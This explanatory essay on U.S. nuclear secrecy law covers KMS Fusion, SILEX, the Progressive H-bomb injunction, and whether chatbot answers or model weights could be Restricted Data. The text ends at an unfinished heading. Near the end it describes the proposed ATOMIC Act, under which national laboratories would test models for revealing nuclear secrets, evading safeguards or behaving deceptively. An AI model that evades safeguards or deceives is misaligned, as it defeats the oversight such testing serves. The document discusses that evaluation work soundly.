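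Nearly forty years later, Brueckner called the Commission strict but reasonable and thought it had delayed KMS by only a few months. Wellerstein noted that letters from the time give a different impression.

### Livermore publishes first

Siegel was angrier, and told newspapers that the government was trying to silence his company. In May 1972 the government let John Nuckolls, the physicist behind Livermore's laser-fusion work, discuss it at a public conference for the first time. That September he published an outline of the method in *Nature*. Scienceline presents this as the government's response to Siegel, and says KMS lost most of its competitive advantage because any laboratory could now enter the field.

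Nobody had warned Brueckner. He was upset that Nuckolls could publish material that secrecy had kept out of Brueckner's own papers, although he did not blame Nuckolls or the Commission. The Commission had first stopped KMS from claiming credit in public, then let a government laboratory do so.

KMS had lost the right to decide who could know about its work and when, but it did not object to secrecy as such. A company can profit from a secret it controls, and LastTechAge repeats a story that when Livermore scientists came to check KMS's results in 1974, the company declared a key piece of equipment proprietary, moved it to a closet and posted guards at the door.

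### What KMS lost

Siegel put much of his own fortune into KMS, and the oil company Burmah also invested. Private investors paid for all the company's work until 1974, according to *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (Staats, 1978), a report by the head of the General Accounting Office. On 1 May 1974, KMS produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States. Time reported that the company called the result a "definitive step" towards taming fusion.

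By then the company was in trouble for reasons that had little to do with secrecy. Brueckner later said that its early calculations had underestimated the laser energy it needed by a factor of about a thousand. He left in 1974, when the company could find no new investors, and had to hand over his patent rights.

The government then became the company's main customer. KMS received its first contract, for $350,000, in February 1975. The next month Siegel had a fatal stroke while asking the Joint Committee for support. By February 1978 the company had received about $22 million in federal funds, mainly to make fuel pellets and run experiments that supported the national laboratories. KMS closed in 1990 after losing its federal funding. Three years later the Energy Department decided to declassify parts of Livermore's laser-fusion research, as Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from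 Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported.

The $22 million funded new research. It did not compensate KMS for the earlier restrictions, and there is no sign that the company ever claimed compensation. KMS lost some time, some freedom in hiring and much of its lead because of secrecy, but it would probably have failed commercially anyway.

### An eleven-year patent application

Several laws could apply to the same invention. Brueckner filed one of his patent applications, for fuel pellets, on 13 July 1970, and officials treated it as Restricted Data. That October the Patent Office also imposed a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to publish. The order lasted until October 1974, two years after Nuckolls's article.

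The Patent Office then refused the patent for a different reason. The 1954 Act bars patents on inventions useful solely in an atomic weapon, and the office's appeal board thought the pellets might fall under that ban. The Energy Department took Brueckner's side, and in June 1980 a federal court overturned the refusal because the pellets clearly had other uses.

Brueckner finally received the patent in October 1981. Patents then ran for seventeen years from the date of grant, so the delay did not shorten its term. But KMS lacked the patent during the years when it most needed to impress investors. He never made any money from the patents because they belonged to KMS.

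Other inventors faced similar waits. In 1979 the Energy Department renewed secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications, and such orders lasted eleven years on average. Inventors who did not apply for a patent still had to report nuclear inventions directly to the department.

### Private centrifuge research

The Commission had already tried to bring private work under its rules. In 1960 several American companies wanted to research the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. The Commission could not easily refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work and American firms would fall behind without the research. But a centrifuge plant might be small and easy to hide, so the technology could help other countries make bombs.

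The United States dealt with the foreign part of this problem through an understanding on secrecy with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, in effect since 1960. Burr points out in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* that this understanding did not prevent the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from stealing the technology and spreading it to Iran and North Korea.

In the United States, the Commission's staff first proposed that companies wanting to see the Commission's centrifuge data should accept the Commission's secrecy rules, share their results and license their inventions to the government for a royalty. These terms would not apply to companies that wanted no secret data. By November 1960 the staff had changed their minds, and the regulation that took effect in April 1961 applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired".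 A company could therefore be required to give the Commission its own data without receiving any in return.

By 1964 the Commission's contractors were far ahead of private industry, and the staff wanted to end private access. They drafted a regulation for what they came to call "Private Restricted Data". Anyone who wanted to pass on such information, even someone who had never worked on a government project, would need a permit.

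The Commission first showed the draft privately to the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented utilities and equipment makers. The Forum's members worried that the Commission would let their trade secrets reach competitors, but they did not raise constitutional objections. They were pleased when the next draft protected proprietary information and provided for royalties.

In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, argued that controlling private research was such a drastic step that Congress would have plainly authorized it if it had meant to. He said the clauses the Commission relied on either stated general policy or dealt with contractors and licensees. The Commission's lawyer, Franklin Parks, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit" but replied that Barrett had ignored how anxious Congress had been in 1946 to protect the secret of the bomb.

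The 1946 hearings offer some support for Parks. The Secretary of War had complained to the senators that the Espionage Act did not cover military information "discovered or developed by private persons", so they had at least heard about the gap. But the 1954 Act also limits the Commission's power over information to what Congress has granted by law. A 1980 article in the George Washington Law Review, which the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, concluded that officials could not regulate how private researchers handled their own data. At most, the researchers were subject to the criminal penalties for harmful disclosure.

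The Commission published the proposal for comment in May 1967. The New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee called the definition of Restricted Data "fragile support" for such a large restriction on private people, and concluded that the rule violated the First and Fifth Amendments. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the rule was a prior restraint.

The Commission published a revised version of the rule that December, still insisting on its authority. But no general permit system seems to have been in force by 1980, when the House committee concluded that private citizens did not have to submit such data for clearance.

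### A Princeton term paper

In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public sources to write a term paper on the design of an atomic bomb. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised him. It is doubtful that the government classified the paper, though popular accounts often claim it did.

On the born-secret interpretation, his paper could be secret without an official classifying it. People who tell the story usually mean that an official made a decision about it, but there is little evidence that one did. When two directors of the Energy Department's classification office recalled private work that the government had treated as secret, they mentioned laser fusion and uranium enrichment, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy.

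The federation also distinguishes new inventions from cases in which a writer works out something the government already knows and keeps secret, as Howard Morland did in his article on the hydrogen bomb. Phillips belongs in the second group. He had no company or patent that secrecy could damage, so there was no question of compensating him. He later published a book about the episode.

### An Australian invention in 2001

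An Australian company, Silex Systems, privately developed SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. In 2001 the Energy Department declared parts of it Restricted Data. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) says the government had not used this power over private information since then, and calls the policy "constitutionally questionable".

The department relied on the definition the Commission had used for KMS, now subject to the department's 1998 regulation on privately generated information. Silex Systems still owned its process but could no longer freely publish or share it. The company is not known to have received compensation. The restriction may have done it little harm, because the few businesses able to build an enrichment plant could obtain security clearances, and General Electric took a licence in 2006.

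The federation's newsletter first called SILEX the only case of its kind. Department officials corrected this by pointing to KMS and to another laser enrichment process. One of them described "a long history" of officials approaching private researchers whose work might need review. In a 1972 notice, for example, the Commission asked anyone who had demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to contact it for guidance on secrecy. Much of the government's control over private research may therefore have come through conversations that left no public record.

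### Whether secrecy takes property

A company whose research becomes Restricted Data keeps its notebooks and machines but may be unable to sell what it has learned. Suppose private buyers would pay $50 million for a process the company developed. If the government seized the process, it would owe the company about $50 million. If the government kept the process secret and remained the only possible buyer, it might offer $5 million. The company would lose $45 million, and the public would gain whatever security the secrecy provided. One argument is that the Fifth Amendment should require compensation for secrecy as well as seizure, because otherwise a few inventors bear the cost of protecting everyone.

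In 1964 the Commission's staff considered forbidding private individuals to share or receive any centrifuge data, but rejected the idea because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether those individuals were losing property without due process and compensation.

Parks answered for the government in a March 1965 memorandum. He thought the milder rule was a reasonable use of sovereign power to protect national security, for which the government "would not be financially liable". He cited *Horowitz v. United States*, a 1925 case about a man who had bought silk from the Army. A federal embargo on rail shipments delayed the silk while its price fell, and the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe him damages for a general public measure. But Horowitz had sued for breach of contract, so the case helps the government more against a company with a disrupted contract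 than against one that has lost the use of its own invention.

A better precedent for Parks would have been the Supreme Court's 1958 decision on gold mines that the government had ordered to close during the Second World War. The Court ruled that the owners were not entitled to payment, because the government had regulated the mines without taking possession of them. Secrecy is similar in that officials do not take possession of the laboratory. However, the mine order was a temporary wartime measure, whereas Restricted Data can stay secret indefinitely.

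Later decisions have made the inventor's argument somewhat stronger. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Courts also consider how much a rule costs the owner and whether it upsets the reasonable expectations behind his investment. KMS's case would have been mixed on that test. Brueckner told Wellerstein he had expected the Commission to approve, but he knew how the hydrogen bomb was designed, and the law had been in force for more than twenty years. A researcher who had never held a clearance and had used only private money would have a better claim.

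An inventor under a patent secrecy order can claim compensation for the damage it causes, but the Atomic Energy Act has no equivalent for information that becomes Restricted Data. In 1980 Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, said the department did not accept that anyone could privately own information on weapon design. For other nuclear inventions, he thought the patent secrecy law and the Atomic Energy Act together already let officials prevent unfair losses.

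Few inventors had obtained money this way, and the House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". The Patent Compensation Board had received two claims involving secrecy orders. It rejected one, and the other ended in a $120,000 settlement that also gave the government all rights to the invention. The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, or about one for every thousand secrecy orders requested through the armed services' patent board. It had denied ten of the claims.

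Defence officials argued that an invention with no market except the government had no provable value if the government did not use it. That argument would not have worked against KMS, which hoped to sell power reactors to private customers. But to win any compensation for the four years of its secrecy order, KMS would have had to show what it could have earned in those years from a process that did not yet work.

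## The Progressive case of 1979

In March 1979 the U.S. government asked a court to block a magazine article under the Atomic Energy Act, apparently for the first time. The Progressive was a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. Its editors had opposed the nuclear arms race for years and wanted to tell their readers how a hydrogen bomb works. Unlike KMS Fusion, the magazine had no contract with the government.

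### The article and the offer to rewrite it

In 1978 the editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to look into nuclear secrecy. Morland was a former air force captain who had taken only a few science courses at university. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), he spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials and visiting weapons plants and museums.

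Morland thought that officials used secrecy to keep the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. He reasoned that if he could work out what many people considered the ultimate secret, foreign governments could too, so secrecy mainly kept Americans ignorant.

In February 1979 Sam Day, the managing editor, sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who had no access to secret information on hydrogen bombs and who later wrote *Born Secret*. They found serious technical errors, some plausible ideas that were new to them, and none of the numbers a bomb designer would need. Most of them thought publication would do no harm. One, George Stanford, worried that removing the hydrogen bomb's mystique might prompt somebody to start work on one. Day replied that removing the mystique was one of the article's main purposes.

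Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. He urged the editors not to print the article and, when they refused, gave his copy to the Energy Department.

On 27 February the editors themselves sent the department the article and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Judge Robert Warren described what happened next in his first published opinion on the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). Two officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish. The next day an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, met the editors and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that they could print the rest. The government wanted to remove about a fifth of the article, or roughly 670 words based on the 3,350-word length given in Time's *A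 judge uses "prior restraint"*.

On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order, and the government sued the next day. The first judge disqualified himself, and Warren, who sat in Milwaukee, took over. On 9 March he issued a temporary restraining order, which barred publication until the court could hold a fuller hearing. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, later complained that Warren had not read the article before issuing the order (Knoll, in *Wrestling with Leviathan*).

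The next day, Secretary of Energy James Schlesinger telephoned leading newspapers to reassure their editors and discourage anyone from printing the article elsewhere. When one editor asked whether he was worried about the precedent or the article itself, he said that he was worried about both and that either would be sufficient.

### What the experts swore

Warren relied on affidavits (sworn written statements). Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, wrote that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread and "irreparably impair the national security of the United States". Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, expected it to substantially increase the risk of proliferation, and Schlesinger also warned of irreparable harm.

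Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell, was the government's most impressive scientific witness. He wrote that the article correctly described the essential design of the bomb, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew these ideas. Robert Thorn, acting director of the Los Alamos laboratory, said the article was perhaps as suggestive as the outline in which Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam first proposed the American design.

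In May, the magazine printed excerpts from both sides' affidavits as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. One government witness pointed out that the countries with hydrogen bombs had taken two to nine years to develop them after their first fission bombs, and argued that the article would shorten that time. Another admitted that he was not a scientist and could not judge the article's technical significance himself.

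The defence also had witnesses from inside the weapons programme. Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Kidder had once held extensive responsibility for designing hydrogen bombs. Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, listed public sources, including an encyclopaedia article by Teller himself, from which he thought a physicist could quickly reach Morland's conclusions. One defence witness said this would take hours rather than years. Another argued that people who work with secret documents daily are badly placed to judge what an outsider could deduce without them.

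The two groups were partly answering different questions. Bethe was mainly describing what people had published, and he could be right that nobody had printed a correct account even if Postol was right that a good physicist could work one out. But how much the article would help another country depended on whether its physicists could work out the ideas themselves, and Bethe's belief that outsiders did not know them was only indirect evidence about that.

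Secrecy also hampered the defence. Five university physicists supported the magazine but could not legally read the article. The Justice Department had refused three of them security clearances before the hearing, and the other two refused on principle to accept one. The magazine's lawyers could see the secret filings after they received security clearances, but could not discuss them with their clients.

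The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the editors, suggested that Warren appoint an independent panel of experts. He declined because he thought a panel would only add to the opinions he already had.

### Warren's reasoning

The government sought a preliminary injunction, which would ban publication until a full trial. It had to show that it was reasonably likely to win and that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. Warren also had to weigh the public interest and the harm to each side. The order would be a prior restraint, which forbids publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards, so he began with a heavy presumption against it.

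He ruled on 26 March, rejecting the defendants' main factual claim. He concluded that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb which he could not find in public sources. He also thought it took skill to pick out the relevant facts from a mass of public information, and gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine.

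Warren held in a single sentence that the Act's ban on communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data covers publishing in a magazine. He gave no reasons. Goodale had published an argument for the opposite reading three days earlier, but Warren did not mention it in his opinion.

The Supreme Court had refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Warren thought this case was different for three reasons. The Pentagon Papers dealt with events between three and twenty years old. The government had given no convincing reason why publishing them would damage national security rather than merely embarrass it. And Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear secrets.

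The third difference is real, as Goodale acknowledged. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government ask for an injunction, and the Espionage Act does not. The second is less accurate. Justice Byron White voted for the newspapers in 1971 even though he was confident that publication would do substantial damage. The government lost because it had not met a very demanding test. In Justice Potter Stewart's words, it had to show that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

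Warren then had to decide whether the defendants had "reason to believe" that the data would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The government argued that they did because its officials had told them so. Knoll swore that he was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the country. Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe it would harm the country, but he did not explain how much weight he gave to the officials' warnings. If such a warning is enough, the government can establish the mental element of the offence by warning a writer before publication.

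In the rest of the opinion, Warren mostly considered the consequences of ruling wrongly. He accepted that a "mistake in ruling against The Progressive will seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", but a mistake in the magazine's favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". A later court could lift a wrongful ban, but the deaths would be permanent, and the people killed would lose their press freedom too.

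The judge thought a country would still need a large industry and a team of talented scientists to build a hydrogen bomb, so the article was not a do-it-yourself guide. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs about twenty-six years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the design was less obvious than the defence claimed. He also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He concluded that printing them would be like printing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 a government might prevent. He added that the injunction would have been justified even without the Act.

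Warren was still reluctant to issue the injunction because he knew of no order of this kind against a publication in American history. He adjourned until two o'clock that afternoon and offered the parties a panel of five mediators, made up of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge as chairman. If they failed to agree, he would issue the injunction.

The magazine's lawyer, Earl Munson, said its First Amendment rights were not negotiable. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, quotes Judge Warren as saying he had hoped to avoid "a dangerous precedent". He issued the injunction that day.

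### Two reports on a library shelf

In May the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction because the secret was already public. They had found two reports on weapons development that the government had mistakenly declassified in full, and that had been available in the open section of the Los Alamos library for several years. The two sides formally agreed that one of the reports revealed all three ideas that the government considered the essential secret.

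The defendants also produced newspaper and magazine articles published during the case, including two that the Milwaukee Sentinel printed at the end of April and the start of May.

Warren heard the argument behind closed doors on 12 June and rejected it three days later, in a second opinion also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He relied on a 1975 federal appeals court ruling that classified information is not in the public domain unless it has been officially disclosed. In his view, an accidental declassification did not count, and the government could correct its mistake. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports. He dismissed the newspaper articles as speculative, and said that only Morland had described all three ideas accurately and in detail.

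The 1975 ruling was a questionable guide because it came out of the government's dispute with Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed secrecy agreements and written a book about the agency. It made sense to hold him to a strict definition of the public domain, because readers would take his word as confirmation of what had been rumour. Morland had signed no such agreement and had no inside knowledge that would let him confirm anything.

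Warren's position had also narrowed. In his June opinion he recalled finding in March that information on possibly two of the three ideas was already public, and that the third justified the injunction. According to Knoll, the government, which had suppressed the three ideas for six months, eventually conceded that two were public and said that Morland had got the third wrong.

The defendants could not read the June opinion. Knoll had still not seen it when he wrote about the case for the November issue.

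### How the case ended

The defendants had appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, which set a hearing for September. They asked the Supreme Court to order an earlier one, but it refused on 2 July, largely because the defendants had been slow themselves (U.S. Supreme Court, 1979). They had proposed an 89-day schedule for written arguments, had not objected to the September date, and had taken 81 days to file their first full brief. A dissenting justice thought that appeals courts should review any ban on publication without unnecessary delay, whatever the defendants had done.

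Meanwhile, the lawsuit was spreading the information it was meant to protect. The Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's public affidavits had confirmed that Morland's description was essentially right, which nobody could have learned from public sources. The Energy Department classified their letter. The Daily Californian, a student newspaper at Berkeley, defied the government and printed it. In all, seven newspapers printed the letter, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopaedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. When a copy of Morland's article turned up in Australia, the government sent a physicist and a lawyer there to investigate.

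Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He submitted the designs to the Energy Department for clearance, and the first design it classified would win. He described what he had learned in an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy and asked why the government had not prosecuted prominent insiders who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. The department classified that letter too.

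A three-judge panel heard the appeal on 13 September. By then the government was arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. On 15 September the government obtained an order to stop the Daily Californian from printing Hansen's letter. Another newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed the letter in full on 16 September, and the Justice Department announced the next day that it was dropping both cases.

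The department said that the letter had made the injunction pointless. The defendants suspected that the department was afraid of losing. DeVolpi and colleagues describe the withdrawal as coming "with an almost audible sigh of relief", and Knoll notes newspaper reports that most of the department's lawyers on the case had wanted to drop it. The two explanations could both be true. The letter probably did make the injunction useless, but the government had continued the case despite earlier disclosures, including its own release of the two reports. After a difficult hearing, it had more reason to drop the case over this one, and withdrawing also prevented the judges from ruling on the Act.

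The magazine's lawyers asked the appeals court to decide the case anyway, warning that the government could do the same thing again and drop the next case before anyone could review it. The court lifted the injunction on 28 September, ending more than six months of restraint. On 1 October it dismissed the case in a one-word published decision, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1979).

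Morland's article appeared in the November issue. The Justice Department investigated possible violations of the Act and the court orders, but announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone. Knoll said the case had put an "almost catastrophic" strain on the magazine's finances. The Act provided no compensation for this, because the government had delayed the article but had not taken any property.

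### What the case settled

The district court issued one preliminary injunction, which the appeals court later lifted. Judge Warren decided only that the government was likely to win at trial, and no trial took place. His opinions do not bind other courts, though other judges may find them persuasive.

No higher court decided whether "communicates" includes publishing, or whether Congress can constitutionally make information secret when a private person works it out from public sources. The government's lawyers had defended this born-secret rule in their briefs, but Warren did not examine it closely. He described a narrower claim, that the government could restrict public information if, once assembled, it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Under the born-secret rule, information can be Restricted Data without any such threat. A judge could therefore agree with what Warren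 wrote about hydrogen bombs and still strike down the rule as applied to a harmless fact about reactors.

Lawyers disagree about how much the opinions still matter. The Middle Tennessee State University entry says they continue to provide precedent for decisions about classified information. The law firm Pashman Stein, in a commentary from the first Trump administration, treated the case as a sign of how a court might rule if the government tried to stop the media from publishing leaked CIA files. In 1979, Anthony Lewis of the New York Times had already called the restraint "a dangerous precedent ready for use" by other administrations. People now also cite the case in arguments about AI. It is weak authority for all of these uses, but judges have little else to consult because the government has so seldom asked for an order blocking publication.

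### Whether Warren was right

The New York Times changed its position during the case. On 11 March it considered a week or two of restraint tolerable for a monthly magazine. By 25 March it was saying that the government had not proved its case, and after the ruling it wrote that Warren had given in to distinguished witnesses whose judgment he felt unable to dispute.

There is a more basic problem with his reasoning, which is that he used two standards that do not fit together. Comparing the two possible mistakes is a way of weighing expected harm. Suppose *p* is the extra chance of nuclear war that publication would cause, *D* is the harm of that war, and *C* is the harm of a wrongful ban. On this approach a judge should ban publication if

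*p* × *D* > *C*

With stakes this high, Warren's weighing of harms could justify banning almost anything written about nuclear weapons. If nuclear war is a million times worse than a wrongful ban, a chance of just over one in a million that publication would lead to war is enough to justify the ban. Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case required the damage to be practically certain, however terrible it might be. Warren claimed to have met that kind of test as well, but he wrote that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country to move faster. He described this as damage that "will result" only in his formal findings.

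The harm was hardly immediate either, because a country that read the article would still need years of work and a large industry to build a bomb.

Stewart's test may not suit this kind of information, however. If a newspaper prints the sailing date of a troopship, the damage follows within days, and the navy may still be able to delay the ship. If a magazine prints a weapon design, the damage may take ten years to appear, but nobody can prevent it after publication, so a court can only act beforehand. Warren was also ruling at an early stage and could lift the injunction later if the warnings he had received turned out to be wrong. Three cabinet members had warned him of harm to national security, and a physicist of Bethe's standing had told him that the article described the bomb's essential design.

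The ban was also limited, because Warren's order covered only the Restricted Data. Morland could have published most of his article at once. Even the Argonne physicists, when they first read the draft, thought he could make his case against secrecy with far less detail. But Morland was arguing that an amateur could find the secret, and the only convincing way to show this was to print what he had found. If the government could remove those passages, readers would have to take its word that there was something worth hiding.

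Hansen's letter is weaker evidence for Morland's position than it seems, even though Hansen was another amateur and had not seen the article. By the time the letter appeared, six months of affidavits and news stories had made it widely known that Morland's description was broadly correct. We therefore can't infer from the letter what an amateur, or a foreign laboratory, could have done in February 1979.

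DeVolpi and colleagues argue that Morland's ideas had almost no value to another country without official confirmation, because a weapons designer could not tell which of them were right. The government supplied that confirmation to win its injunction, which counts against its decision to sue. If officials had said nothing, about 40,000 subscribers and newsstand readers would have received an unverified article by a man with little scientific training. But the next writer might have had better information, and the government would have found it harder to object after letting Morland publish.

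Warren wrote that only time could show whether the choice was as stark as he feared. India claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, and there is no public evidence that Morland's article helped either country. That makes the prediction of irreparable harm look exaggerated, though a weapons programme that had used the article would be unlikely to say so.

The debate continued a quarter of a century later, when the *Cardozo Law Review* published a symposium on the case (Vol. 26, Iss. 4, 2005) with contributions from Morland and Kidder. At the related conference, a speaker from the Wisconsin Project, which works against nuclear proliferation, said that the problem was now keeping information about the bomb in rather than getting it out (*Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*). His example was Libya, which had bought a workable bomb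 design. This supports Warren's belief that such information is valuable to governments that want a bomb. But Libya got its design from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which an injunction against a magazine could not have stopped. The speaker also thought the press was essential in pushing governments to guard their secrets better.

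## Nuclear law and AI: what it already reaches and what has been proposed

Congress has passed no nuclear-style law for artificial intelligence, but the existing Atomic Energy Act may already cover some of what AI models write. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that in 1954 Congress added the "design" of atomic weapons to the definition of Restricted Data, which had covered only their manufacture and use. This small change matters for AI because a chatbot might produce a weapon design, although it cannot manufacture a weapon.

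### When a chatbot's answer could be secret

If someone asks a chatbot how a hydrogen bomb works, the model might combine published physics into a correct explanation that nobody has printed before. Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this explanation may well be Restricted Data as soon as the model writes it. They see a "high chance" that the law would treat it as an illegal disclosure, even if every fact in it came from public sources.

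They rely mainly on the 1979 injunction against The Progressive, though they accept that the ruling does not bind other courts. They also repeat the doubtful story that the government classified a Princeton student's term paper on bomb design, but their argument does not depend on it.

If officials suspected that a model's output contained nuclear secrets, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the developer to examine that output.

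Most nuclear questions put to a chatbot would cause no problem, since information on civilian nuclear power is no longer secret. The risk lies in questions about weapon design and some methods of making weapons material. Even on those subjects, the Energy Department's 1998 regulation leaves each decision about privately generated information to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who could not rule on every answer a popular chatbot gives.

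### Who communicates the answer, and what they know

The Act punishes people and organisations, not models, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person or organisation communicated the secret. Many developers keep their models closed, meaning the weights stay on computers they control and users receive only answers. The developer is then the obvious defendant, because its service sent the text. It could reply that the user drew the answer out and that no employee chose or even saw the words. The user might also be guilty if he wanted the answer for a foreign government.

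It would be harder to prove that the developer had "reason to believe" that somebody would use the answer to harm the United States or help another country. Zhang and Henderson point out that developers discuss such dangers openly. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that models were "substantially closer" to posing real risks in fields including nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson also think that Judge Warren inferred the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the article, and that a court could reason the same way about a developer.

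This part of their argument is weak. Morland wrote the disputed text himself, and officials had told his editors that the passages contained Restricted Data. A developer that has warned about nuclear risks in general does not know that a particular answer contains a secret, let alone what the user will do with it.

Suppose a model gives out Restricted Data ten times a month, and one recipient in a thousand works for a foreign weapons programme. The developer would expect to help such a programme about once every eight years. That is a serious risk, but it hardly gives the developer reason to believe that anyone *will* misuse a particular answer. If courts held developers' public warnings against them, they would also encourage developers to stop giving warnings.

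The case would be much stronger if officials had tested the model and told the developer that it was revealing secrets, and the developer had kept running it unchanged.

Federal contractors can break the Act even if they expect no harm, and several AI developers are contractors. Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed its deal hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that Anthropic had already put its Claude models into classified government systems. For these companies, an official warning that an answer was restricted might be enough to make disclosing it a violation.

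### Published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. If a user then runs the model on his own computer and extracts a bomb design, the developer has sent him only the weights. To hold the developer responsible, a court would probably have to find that the weights themselves were Restricted Data.

Zhang and Henderson think a model's weights might be secret if they hold nuclear information that the public can retrieve. Perhaps only the weights that carry this information would be secret, but developers can't reliably identify them, so in practice the whole file would be affected. For closed models, Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the answers might be secret, because the developer can filter them.

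That distinction makes sense as policy but fits the Act poorly. Congress defined Restricted Data by subject, so a bomb design is Restricted Data whether it is in a locked safe or on a desk. If a set of weights is Restricted Data once a developer publishes it, it was already Restricted Data on the developer's own computers.

It would be more consistent to distinguish a model that has memorised a design from one that can work it out. On the born-secret interpretation, a physicist's calculation becomes secret when she reaches the answer, but nobody would say her brain was already secret because she could do the calculation. A model that derives a design from basic physics resembles the physicist, while one that can recite a leaked report resembles a copy of the report. Testers might struggle to tell the two apart.

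Under any legal theory, the government would have to act before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them after thousands of people have downloaded them. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for nuclear secrets. Large companies can already talk to officials privately, but smaller ones may not know whom to ask. Zhang and Henderson also ask whether secrecy is still the right tool if ordinary people can use models that can reconstruct the secrets.

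### State laws on nuclear risks from AI

The Act could also limit how American states regulate AI. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if their models helped to cause mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law may already regulate nuclear information so fully that parts of such a bill would have no effect.

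The argument may be right about a state rule on what a model can reveal, but it is less convincing for injury claims. In 1984 the Supreme Court let the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium, seek punitive damages under state law, even though nuclear safety is a federal matter.

### The ATOMIC Act

An AI developer's ordinary staff cannot tell whether an answer is Restricted Data, because they do not know what the government keeps secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, has that information. It has worked voluntarily with Anthropic on a tool to detect dangerous nuclear questions, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool*.

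On 27 July 2026, Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act. The bill would write such work into law by directing the nuclear agency to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI. Its name recalls the Atomic Energy Act, but its official title does not mention amending that act.

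The ATOMIC Act, introduced by Reps. Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have national laboratories test whether AI models reveal sensitive nuclear information, evade their safeguards or behave deceptively (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). The programme would run for seven years and cover developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. These developers would have to give the testers secure access and technical information, with protection for trade secrets.

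The bill borrows most directly from the 1946 Act in its definition of an "AI nuclear incident". Deseret News (2026) lists several kinds, including the loss of control of nuclear weapons and "the generation of restricted data". A single AI answer to a curious student could therefore count as a nuclear incident if it contained restricted data.

Maloy's legislative assistant, Andrew Caprio, told the newspaper that the bill was "not putting guardrails" on AI and that any limits would come later. He also thought that testing the largest companies would effectively test smaller ones, since many of them train their models on the larger companies' models. But a smaller company can copy a model's knowledge without its safeguards, so tests of the larger model may miss some risks in the smaller one.

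The sponsors describe neither public ownership nor licensing, so they copy only the 1946 Act's secrecy. But their programme could make the existing criminal law easier to use. If a national laboratory told a developer that its model gave out Restricted Data, the developer would have the knowledge that most developers now lack.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

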